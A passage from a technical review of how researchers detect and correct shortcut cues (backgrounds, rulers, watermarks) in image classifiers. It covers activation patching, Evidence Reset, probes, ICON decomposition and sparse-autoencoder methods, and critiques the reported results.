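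Enlarging the mask delayed lock-in but did not remove it, so the measured depth depends partly on how tightly the mask fits. In the transformer, even the enlarged masks left out the class token. Patching the class token together with the cue's tokens would show whether the cue's influence had moved to the class token. *Dyslexify* (2025) makes this plausible for another cue, text written in an image. In the vision transformers of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions, attention heads move information about the text into the class token, where it appears abruptly in the second half of the layers.

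The experiments remove cues but never restore them. If the background tokens and the class token hold the same information about a lake and either is enough on its own, the pair counts as locked in, even though the background tokens alone could still produce the full effect.

Two other studies suggest that the relevant depth depends on the cue and the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks together, one on images in which a cue predicted the label and the other on images in which it did not. The networks in each pair shared some layers, and the researchers varied which ones to estimate how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on images without the misleading correlation.

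Four kinds of network were divided into six blocks each, and no single block accounted for the whole loss. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and later ones by losing information about the intended feature. The data set and type of network explained 87% of the variation in where the encoding took place. These depths are not directly comparable with those for lock-in, because this experiment is about how networks learn shortcuts, whereas lock-in is about how a trained network processes one image.

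*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also finds that diffuse and localised shortcuts have different effects across the layers of a ResNet-18. This is likely because diffuse shortcuts consist of simple features that need little processing.

### Correcting the prediction with Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu use these measurements to build a correction method called *Evidence Reset*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train two small networks to correct its activations. The first takes the image and the cue's mask as input and selects either a layer to correct or no correction. The second replaces the activations at the cue's location in that layer with an estimate of what they would be without the cue, based on the surrounding activations. Comparison images are needed only for training.

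The training target is the layer before lock-in with the highest (1 − L) × W, where L is locality and W is withdrawability. Suppose L and W are 0.9 and 1.0 at an early layer, 0.5 and 0.9 at a middle layer, and 0.3 and 0.3 at a later one. The products are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.21, so the middle layer is the target. By then the network has built up some context to estimate the missing activations, but a local change still works.

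To measure *remaining cue influence*, Wang and Lu calculate how far the corrected probabilities are from those for the comparison image, and divide this by the distance for the uncorrected network. A value of 0 means that the correction reproduces the prediction for the comparison image, and 1 means that it brings the prediction no closer. These are the averages for the two networks:

| Method | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: remaining cue influence | UrbanCars: worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars: remaining cue influence |
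|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Removing the cue from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Correction at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds paper, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest error. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

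Evidence Reset has the best results in the table, but unlike GroupDRO and DFR, it uses a mask showing where the shortcut is in every test image. The fairest comparison is with correction at a fixed layer, which uses the same masks and training pairs. Choosing the layer separately for each image adds 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars, and it improves results in all 12 combinations of data set, network and training run.

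Wang and Lu also compared other ways of changing the activations at the cue's location, averaging the results over both data sets and both networks. Without a correction, worst-group accuracy was 61.8%. Setting the activations to zero at a fixed layer raised it to 78.8%, and replacing them with their average over the training images raised it to 80.6%. Patching in the true activations from the comparison image at a fixed layer gave 84.2%. Evidence Reset reached 85.6% without needing that image, and patching in the true activations at each pair's own target layer reached 87.5%. Accuracy therefore depended on both how realistic the replacement was and which layer was changed.

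### Problems with the comparison

Several values for remaining cue influence don't fit its definition. An uncorrected network should score 1, as it does elsewhere in the paper, but this table gives 0.89 and 0.92. GroupDRO and DFR also make no correction when they classify an image, yet they score between 0.61 and 0.70. Their values must use a different baseline, so they can't be compared directly with those for Evidence Reset.

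If the network receives the comparison image once the cue is removed, the score should be 0, but the table gives 0.36 and 0.41. Giving every Waterbirds image the opposite background turns waterbirds on land into waterbirds on water, and vice versa. This only swaps the groups, so worst-group accuracy should stay near 76% instead of rising to 85.7%. This row probably comes from a different edit.

Wang and Lu conclude that removing a cue from the image works less well than correcting the network internally. Kirichenko and colleagues' results contradict this. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and when they tested it on birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. That is about the same as the 93.1% for Evidence Reset with that network, and well above Wang and Lu's 84.6% for removing the cue. How well removal works depends on what replaces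 the cue.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reported better results for DFR than Wang and Lu did, with 92.9% rather than 89.2% for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Alavi tested Peel, a method that retrains the network on edited images. When Peel selected edits from a library of the data sets' own edits, it beat every method in the comparison that used group labels, on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars. It did less well with automatically generated edits. Evidence Reset is a useful test of whether lock-in matters, but these results don't show that it is the best way to fix a classifier.

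Using opposite backgrounds causes another problem. For a waterbird on land, the comparison image shows the same bird on water, which the network nearly always classifies correctly. A correction that copies this prediction raises worst-group accuracy by reproducing the effect of a helpful background, not by making the network ignore the background. For a waterbird on water, the comparison image has a misleading background, so copying the prediction can make the answer worse.

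ImageNet-9 provides a fairer test. It contains photographs in nine broad classes, and researchers can replace the backgrounds. On images with backgrounds chosen without regard to class, Evidence Reset raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.7% to 64.7%. On objects without a natural background, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 65.0%. Evidence Reset therefore reduces dependence on backgrounds here too, though by less than the Waterbirds results suggest.

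### What the test needs beforehand

The cue must be identified before the test begins, and it must be confined to part of the image. Scanner noise, for example, covers the whole image, so patching a convolutional network would replace the entire layer. Withdrawability would then be 1 at every depth, regardless of what the network did with the noise.

The mask must also cover the whole cue. Wang and Lu tested Evidence Reset on Waterbirds with damaged masks. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with intact masks, unexpectedly far below the 93.8% in their main results. Accuracy fell to 70.7% when the masks had holes amounting to 40% of their area, but only to 80.9% when they were up to 40% too large. A mask that is slightly too big is therefore safer than one that misses part of the cue. Patching at the first layer is almost the same as editing the image, so a withdrawability well below 1 there suggests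 that the mask is incomplete.

The test also needs a believable image without the cue, which is easiest to make for composites such as those in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Wang and Lu made the comparison images for their dog pictures automatically and rejected 7.2% of the pairs for faults such as a damaged object or visible traces of the cue.

Undetected faulty pairs are especially harmful if they become training data. Alavi simulated a simple linear classifier trained on 1,000 edited examples, one of which had lost its intended feature but kept its label. Worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the classifier had fitted that example. This case is extreme because the other examples contained no noise. Standard measures against overfitting made the classifier more tolerant of the faulty example.

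Finally, a classifier can rely on cues other than the one being tested. On UrbanCars, correcting only for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and correcting only for the accompanying object raised it to 65.8%. Correcting for both, each at its own layer, raised it to 80.1%.

Correcting for one cue can make some images harder to classify. Alavi explains this as a loss of accidental support, where the correction removes a shortcut that happened to be helping. Suppose the car adds 1 point towards the right answer, a matching background adds 2, and a mismatched object, which nobody had identified as a shortcut, subtracts 2. The total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the answer is right. Correcting for the background removes its 2 points but leaves the object's effect in place, so the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong.

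## Does a cue represented inside the network have to influence its decision?

A network can represent a cue without using it, so detecting a cue such as a ruler from the network's activations does not show that the cue influences its decision. Detection is easier and more common than patching, which requires a matched image without the cue. It also works for properties with no particular location, such as the scanner model or the patient's sex.

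### Probes and concept directions

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for rulers, a researcher labels images by whether they contain a ruler, runs them through the network and stores the activations at one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for images with a ruler and low for the others. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe is usually right about new images, the layer contains information about rulers.

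A cue represented inside the network may have no effect on its output. Suppose a layer has only two activations, *a* for the darkness of the mole and *b* for the presence of a ruler, and the rest of the network computes the "malignant" score as 3*a* + 0*b*. A probe can detect every ruler from *b*, but changing *b* doesn't change the score.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that trained networks can represent a cue without using it in their decisions. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that probes can recover properties with high accuracy even when those properties are irrelevant to the network's task. The same year, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from networks' representations and found that the predictions often stayed the same.

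A *concept direction*, or concept activation vector, goes a step further. Delzer and Bender define it as the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary between examples with and without the concept. TCAV, the concept test described earlier, calculates a class score's sensitivity to it:

sensitivity = ∇<sub>h</sub>s · v

Here *s* is the class score, *h* the layer's activations and *v* the concept direction. In the example above, a direction along *b* alone has a sensitivity of zero, which is correct.

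It is hard to find a direction that represents only the ruler. Delzer and Bender warn that when a confound is correlated with the intended feature, the direction can mix the two. Take the invented test set of 1,000 moles from the first section, where 95% of the images with a ruler are malignant and 5% of those without one are. Suppose one activation is 1 for malignant moles and 0 for benign ones, and another is 1 for images with a ruler and 0 for the rest. A common way to find the ruler direction is to subtract the average activations for images without a ruler from the average for images with one. The result is 1 for the ruler activation and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the lesion activation. A step in this direction raises the score of a network that uses only the lesion, so the test gives a false alarm. Using images in which rulers are equally common in both classes would reduce the 0.90 to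 zero.

Probes can also miss cues that influence the decision. If an image contains a ruler exactly when two activations have the same sign, no weighted sum of the two can detect the ruler, but a later layer can. Wang and Lu make a related point about methods that erase a concept from a layer. A cue that a linear probe can no longer find may still affect the decision because the network encodes it nonlinearly, holds it in other activations or has already used it in later computation.

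### Probes and patches on a counting network

Huang and Chang used both probes and patches on their shape-counting transformer, so the two methods' results can be compared directly. Each shape was either a square covering one image token or a rectangle covering three. The dataset had 100 images for each count from 1 to 10, and the trained network counted correctly in all of them, including the quarter held out for testing.

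The patches were the swaps described earlier between an image with a square (A) and a rectangle (B) and an image with only A. They covered the tokens at B's position, A's token and the class token. Huang and Chang measured how each swap affected the score for "2" minus the score for "1".

They sampled a shape token, a background token and the class token from each image. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe for each kind of token to predict the total number of shapes. The table compares the results.

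| Activations | Layers | Can a probe read the total count? | Does swapping them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at B's position | Early | Poorly | Yes |
| Token of A, which is in both images | Middle | Imprecisely | Yes |
| Shape tokens | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, with about 90% accuracy or more | No |
| Class token | Final | Yes | Yes |

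In the third and fourth rows, the information is readable but has no measurable effect. Even the background tokens contained the count in the final layers. The architecture explains part of this, as it does for lock-in. In a mole classifier, a probe might therefore detect a ruler from the lesion's tokens in late layers, when those tokens no longer influence the diagnosis.

Swapping the class token in the middle layers has no effect, but this doesn't prove that the network ignores the count it contains. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention is still writing information from the image tokens into the class token, which would weaken the effect of a swap. If they are right, the network may use the count in the class token but also have another copy elsewhere. Swapping the class token and the shape tokens together would test this.

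The second row shows the opposite mismatch, where activations affect the answer even though a probe reads them poorly. This evidence is weaker because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the patch only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. A token that roughly indicates "more than one shape" could be enough to move the answer but not enough for the probe to identify the exact count.

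Tests with three shapes fit this explanation. Huang and Chang took a rectangle's tokens from an image that also contained two squares and copied them into a run on an image with only the rectangle. At layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), the answer rose from 1 to 2, but it never reached 3, the source image's count. The tokens moved the answer towards that count without containing the exact number.

### The same cue in biased and unbiased networks

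Huang and Chang's network was supposed to use the count. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement studied the same distinction for shortcuts in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained a network on data with a shortcut and used an automated method to find recurring visual patterns in its activations. Some patterns predicted the label in the biased data but did so less well when the correlation changed, as a shortcut would.

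The researchers then used the same example images to look for these patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still distinguishable from others and corresponded to coherent regions of the image. When the researchers restored the biased distribution, the patterns again predicted the label.

An auditor could therefore test a network on biased images and find a clearly represented cue that matches the label, even if the network was never trained on the biased data. The auditor could mistake this for a shortcut, when the network may only be detecting a visible pattern that matches the label because of how the test images were chosen.

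Gröbner and colleagues tested reliance on the shortcut by weakening the patterns. This changed how much the predictions depended on it, and the effect came from localised regions of the image. The most informative comparison is to weaken the same cue in both networks. If only the first network relies on the cue, its scores should change while the other network's stay about the same.

The shortcut patterns remained traceable through most of the network and weakened only in the final stage, which pools information from different positions. A probe would probably have found them at almost any depth. Wang and Lu's withdrawability, by contrast, can fall to near zero while the cue is still detectable at its original location.

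### How much each layer contributes to the harm

A biased network may also represent the intended feature without using it. Tsoy and Konstantinov provide evidence of this from the experiments described earlier, which compare networks trained on skewed data, where a cue predicts the label, with networks trained on clean data, where it doesn't. The harm is the difference between the two networks' error rates on clean images.

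The last of each network's six blocks is the final linear layer. By training some blocks on clean data and the others on skewed data, Tsoy and Konstantinov calculated two quantities for the early blocks:

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early clean, late skewed)

forgetting = error(early skewed, late clean) − error(all clean)

Encoding measures how much of the harm disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data. Forgetting measures how much harm remains when only the early blocks learn from skewed data. Adding blocks to the early group one at a time gives each block's share.

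These results are for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with a cue that matched the label in more than 99% of the skewed training images. The watermark is a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender in the skewed data.

| Cue | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Share of encoding: blocks 1–4, 5, 6 | Share of forgetting: blocks 1–4, 5, 6 |
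|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (CIFAR-10) | 4.3% | 25.3% | 85%, 16%, 0% | 5%, 19%, 76% |
| Background (Waterbirds) | 2.1% | 18.2% | 65%, 35%, 0% | 5%, 29%, 67% |
| Gender (CelebA) | 5.9% | 19.4% | 30%, 65%, 6% | 4%, 16%, 80% |

When the cue is a watermark, training on skewed data adds 21 percentage points of error. Training the first four blocks on clean data and the last two on skewed data removes about 85% of that added error. Training still rewards the last two blocks for using the watermark, but the first four provide less information about it.

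In the forgetting results, about a quarter of the harm remained when the first five blocks learned from skewed data and only the final layer learned from clean data. The first five blocks must therefore have kept much of the information needed to recognise the objects, even though a final layer trained on skewed data used it poorly. This helps explain why deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, can work so well.

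The cue also affects where encoding happens. The first four blocks account for most of the encoding of the watermark, and the fifth for most of the encoding of gender. These shares depend on the order in which blocks join the early group. When Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the blocks separately on the watermark, the encoding shares added up to 144% and the forgetting shares to only 11%, because the blocks interact.

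This method intervenes on the training data, so it provides good evidence that the skew caused the harm. But it requires clean data and training new networks, and a hospital can't use it to determine whether a classifier it has bought relied on a ruler in a particular photograph.

### Separating correlated properties with ICON

Rane and colleagues designed ICON decomposition to audit a trained network. It requires the network's activations and a set of images labeled for the properties the auditor wants to check, which the paper calls concepts. Like a probe, it tests for these concepts in a layer, but it analyzes them all together, along with the outcome the network is supposed to predict.

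Testing concepts one at a time can credit the same information to several of them. Suppose rulers alone explain 60% of the variation in a layer's activations across images, and the diagnosis alone explains 50%. Because the two are correlated, together they explain only 62%. Separate tests would make both seem important. If rulers have the stronger association, ICON attributes 60% of the variation to them and an additional 2% to the diagnosis, and reports the other 38% as unexplained.

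When there are many concepts and activations, ICON uses partial least squares. This method finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as strongly as possible, then subtracts what these sums account for and repeats the search on what remains. For each pair of sums, ICON divides the explained variation among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight, which gets all the variation it shares with concepts that have smaller weights.

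This rule reduces false alarms, but it is a convention and does not identify the true cause. If the diagnosis came first in the example, it would get 50% and the ruler only 12%. The rule could therefore give too little credit to a real shortcut that is closely correlated with the diagnosis, and networks are likely to learn such shortcuts.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they knew how much each concept affected each layer. They measured error as the proportion of importance assigned to the wrong concepts. In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's median errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. For the final score, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON, at 0.14 compared with 0.15.

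The simulation also shows why even a perfect decomposition of a hidden layer wouldn't measure reliance. In the earlier of the two hidden layers, concepts that appeared in the image but had no connection with the outcome accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance. The network largely discarded these concepts before the final score, where their share was only 1% to 2%.

Rane and colleagues next used photographs of skin lesions. They added an artefact that looked like the edge of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images, and trained a network for each proportion. ICON then assigned each listed concept an importance in the final scores. As the proportion of images with the artefact rose, the artefact's share of the total importance rose from about 0% to 43%.

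They then audited the network trained without the artefact, using images in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and this score rose with the correlation in the test images. Two kinds of concept direction also gave it substantial importance, although their scores fluctuated.

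This supports the claim that ICON is less easily misled by correlations in the auditor's images. However, the researchers assumed the correct value was zero because the network had never seen the artefact. Networks can respond to unfamiliar inputs, as Jain and colleagues' black squares showed. The researchers could have tested their assumption by inserting the artefact into otherwise identical images and measuring the scores.

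Rane and colleagues also audited two networks that analyse brain scans. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON identified sex as the main concept in the network's output, while a probe also identified the outcome and several health measures. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This suggests that most of the original network's small advantage over guessing came from differences between the sexes, but it doesn't show which features of the scans the network used.

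The other network estimated age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to actual age and left about 22% unexplained. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status highest, but a statistical test that controlled for age and the other selected concepts found no significant link between employment status and the estimate. The test did find links for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, but their ICON scores were all below 1%, so the links were weak.

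ICON changes neither the image nor the activations, so it is not a causal method, and Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted tests. It also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that is missing from the auditor's list. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing or that the network encodes a listed one nonlinearly. In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer the researchers examined.

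### Which claim does the evidence support?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to sort evidence into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its main example is a language model refusing a request. If activations in a layer correlate with refusals, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be predicted from that layer, but needs an intervention to conclude that the activations cause it. The paper argues that researchers often describe evidence of association as if it came from one of the other two levels.

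Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't generally solve this. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) applies to image classifiers the theorem that answering a question at one level of the causal ladder generally requires data from that level. Training a probe on a million images can show more precisely how well a ruler can be decoded from the network's activations, but not how the network's decision would change if the ruler were removed.

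For a suspected ruler shortcut, the methods support these claims:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects the ruler | The layer contains information that predicts whether there is a ruler | Whether the network uses it |
| The score is sensitive to a ruler direction | A small step in that direction changes the score | Whether the direction represents the ruler or something correlated with it |
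| ICON gives the ruler a large share | The layer varies with the ruler in a way that stronger listed concepts don't account for | Whether the ruler causes the decision |
| Networks trained on skewed data make more errors on clean images | Training on the skewed data caused the harm | Whether another trained network relies on the ruler |
| Patching the ruler's activations changes the score | Those activations affect the score in this image | Whether the effect comes only from the ruler |
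| Removing only the ruler from the image changes the score | The network relies on the ruler in this image | How often it does so in other images |

The last two rows are interventions, but removing the ruler can also answer the counterfactual question of whether the network would have called a particular patient's mole malignant if nobody had placed a ruler beside it. The answer is only as reliable as the edit that removes the ruler.

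## Can a network's internal features and circuits reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Probes, ICON and patches of a known cue all require someone to name the suspected shortcut first, so they don't help a hospital that has never noticed the rulers in its photographs. Several research groups therefore start from the network. They look for recurring patterns in its activations or connections without deciding in advance what the patterns should represent, then switch a pattern off or patch it to see whether the output depends on it.

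The search produces only candidate shortcuts. A pattern might correspond to a ruler, to the border of a lesion or to nothing recognisable, and it might not affect the output. Switching it off tests whether it does, but can't show whether the network should use it, since switching off a legitimate feature, such as the lesion's border, would lower the "malignant" score too. A person has to look at the images that activate the pattern and judge whether it is legitimate for the task. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chinese characters, which may be a shortcut for recognising objects but an intended feature for working out where a photograph was taken.

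### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. In the ResNet-50 they used, each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 activations plus a constant. For each class, they multiplied the activations by their weights and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across the class's training images. Each combination, or component, adds a known amount α to the score:

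class score = constant + α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + …

Suppose one component responds to bird feeders and contributes 4 of the 13 points in the "hummingbird" score. Removing it lowers the score to 9. The researchers can calculate this without running the network again, because the score is the sum of the components' contributions and no layers follow that sum.

To see what a component responded to, they started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase the component's α. This works only with a network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. With other networks, the result is noise. They did this for the 128 components that varied most in each class, and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class.

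A researcher then inspected each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heat maps for all of them. If the images mainly showed something other than the class object, the researcher marked the component as a shortcut. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 230 classes remained. They included bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. Bird feeders were clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images.

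Neuhaus and colleagues tested the candidate shortcuts on real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks, three of which were not used in the search, labelled feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds. The lack of a "bird feeder" class weakens this evidence, because the networks had to assign some other label. Photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence, because the networks labelled them "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a "bee" class.

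The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues in a data set called *Spurious ImageNet*. They used the AUC to measure how well a network's probability for a class separates real examples of the class from photographs of the cue alone. A network that didn't rely on the cue should score close to 1. The network used for the search scored 0.630, and a vision transformer trained on the same 1,000 classes scored 0.850. A similar transformer first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues have their own classes, scored 0.917. Because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, these scores don't show how often a network would misclassify a typical picture of a bird feeder.

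Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts a marked component's α from the class score whenever α is positive. It raised the search network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the AUC gain was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had picked the photographs using the same α. When they matched the components to directions in large modern networks, the AUC rose by only 0.002 to 0.025. The networks appear to share these cues, but the components found in one network capture only a small part of how the others use them.

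### Grouping images and their tokens

Kuhn and colleagues look for shortcuts by grouping similar images. They take a ViT-B/16 trained for the task, average each validation image's tokens in the last layer, and sort the images into two clusters. From each cluster they take the 20 most typical images and look for tokens unlike those in the other cluster. A token's score is its average distance from the other cluster's tokens:

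P(p) = (1 / |C<sub>other</sub>|) Σ<sub>q in C<sub>other</sub></sub> ‖K(p) − K(q)‖

K(p) is the token's *key*, a vector that the attention mechanism uses to set how much weight the token gets. A vision-language model describes the image squares represented by the 200 highest-scoring tokens in each cluster, and a language model condenses the descriptions into one suspected shortcut.

A person or a formula can then choose the suspicious cluster. The formula favours a cluster in which most images belong to one class, the network is confident and right about those images, and it is confident and wrong about the rest. Confident mistakes help distinguish a shortcut from an intended feature, but they require images that contain the cue and belong to another class. In the skin-lesion data, only 10 of the 2,000 malignant training images contained the cue, a coloured bandage. The validation set was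 a tenth of the size and had a similar distribution, so it would have had about one such image.

The method then drops any token that resembles the suspicious ones. It can also retrain the last layer on the images with those tokens removed. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives the best result from three other correction methods, all of which use some labels for the cue.

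| Data set and cue | Ordinary training | Tokens dropped | Tokens dropped, last layer retrained | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, coloured bandage | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 66.3 |
| Knee X-rays, added marker | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Cartons and storage containers, Chinese watermark | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 80.3 |

Dropping tokens without retraining is the most direct test of reliance on a cue, because it leaves the network unchanged. On the knee X-rays, it more than doubled the worst-group accuracy. The network could recognise arthritis in most of that group's knees, but the marker had overridden the evidence of it. The method was also selective, dropping at least one token in between 86% and 100% of images with the cue and in at most 8.5% of those without it.

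Fifty people read summaries from three language models and chose the summary most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. But Kuhn and colleagues had taken the summaries from the cluster already identified as suspicious and had checked that the right answer was among them, which a real auditor could not assume. The language models also suggested shortcuts for the other clusters, including "the presence of skin in the image" and a repeated pattern of bones, both of which a medical classifier would be expected to use.

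Each of the three data sets has one dominant cue, so two clusters are a natural choice. On CelebA portraits, the method picked out collars, neckties and jewellery instead of the expected cue, gender. These cues were also correlated with the label, so they may be real shortcuts, but a person would have to check them one by one.

### Switching off a cue that someone has labelled

Other methods examine individual neurons but need to be told what the cue is. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) introduce the *neuron spurious score*. They use Grad-CAM to find the image regions that activate a neuron in the second-to-last layer, then calculate the share of those regions that lies on the cue:

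score = highlighted area on the cue / total highlighted area

A neuron's score for an image is the fraction of its highlighted positions that lie on the cue. If eight of ten lie on a coloured patch beside a mole, the neuron scores 0.8 for that image. The method averages these scores over 50 images, and someone has to outline the cue in every image first.

In a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Switching off every neuron that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Some neurons therefore responded mainly to the patch, but most of the harm didn't depend on them. Many of the remaining neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others.

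Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy in the same network to 71%. It set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, yet the average score of the neurons still in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The improvement came from combining the neurons differently, and much of the information about the patch was still available.

Le and colleagues also tried to remove the parts of the network responsible for benign moles that had a patch. Accuracy on malignant moles with a patch rose from 37% to 45%, but accuracy on malignant moles without one fell from 57% to 49%. Some connections that carried information about the patch must also have helped the network recognise cancer. In vision transformers, neurons focused on the cue were even harder to find, with an average score of 0.23 on skin lesions and 0.14 on Waterbirds.

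A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which must be close to zero for any one image. This encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing, such as a bandage, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to correct a classifier in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Using images labelled for whether they contain the cue, they calculate how strongly each feature's activation correlates with the cue's presence, then zero the 1% of features with the highest correlation. The autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activations from the remaining features, and the original last layer computes the class scores from them.

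The choice of labelled images matters. If most images with a bandage were benign, features for benign moles would correlate with bandages too, and the method might switch them off. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers from all four combinations of class and cue, or images from only one class. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, with 25 labelled images per combination:

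| Network and data set | Ordinary training | Features switched off | Deep feature reweighting | Balanced subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

The method works well for ResNet-50, even with few labels. For AlexNet, an older convolutional network, it does worse than both alternatives on Waterbirds. With 200 labelled images per combination, it also does worse on skin lesions, at 58.9% compared with about 66% for the alternatives. The choice of network seems to affect how cleanly an autoencoder separates a cue from the intended feature.

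On Waterbirds, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed roughly level until the researchers switched off more than 70% of the features. They interpret this as a stable separation between the shortcut and the intended features. The plateau could also mean that most features had little influence on the output, in which case it would be weak evidence of how well the autoencoder had separated the two.

### Reading shortcuts from the weights

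In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to find shortcuts without using labels for the cue. They use a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It converts the input to each layer's MLP into sparse features, then uses these to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

Once trained, the transcoder has fixed weights that describe how one feature can influence another:

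w<sub>s→t</sub> = ⟨Σ<sub>l</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>s,l</sup>, W<sub>enc</sub><sup>t</sup>⟩

W<sub>dec</sub><sup>s,l</sup> is what feature *s* adds to the network at layer *l*, and W<sub>enc</sub><sup>t</sup> is the pattern that activates feature *t*. A large positive weight between the two features means that *s* tends to activate *t*. The researchers multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together, because a large weight between features that never occur together has no practical effect. The result is a map of connections for the whole network, which they call a global concept circuit.

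The map was tested on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing each class's ten most strongly connected features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing ten features chosen by weight alone lowered it only to 48%, and replacing ten chosen at random didn't lower it.

To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues pick the feature with the most influence on a class score, then look for features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active together with it in images of the class. They reason that a cue found in few images of a class shouldn't matter much to the network. The method picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues, so the method can recover known shortcuts. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with only these two classes, which doesn't show how often it gives false alarms.

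The method probably flags some connections that aren't shortcuts. It recognises a shortcut by a high weight between two features that are rarely active together. Unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident, which is why the researchers adjusted the weights, and such a pair would fit the same pattern. So could a rare but legitimate feature, such as the plumage of an uncommon variety of a bird. The method could also miss a real shortcut, which is more serious for medical images. If nearly every X-ray with a disease came from a portable machine, the feature for the word PORTABLE would often be active with the disease feature, and the method would classify it as a genuine cause. Someone still has to interpret each feature and test its effect on the output.

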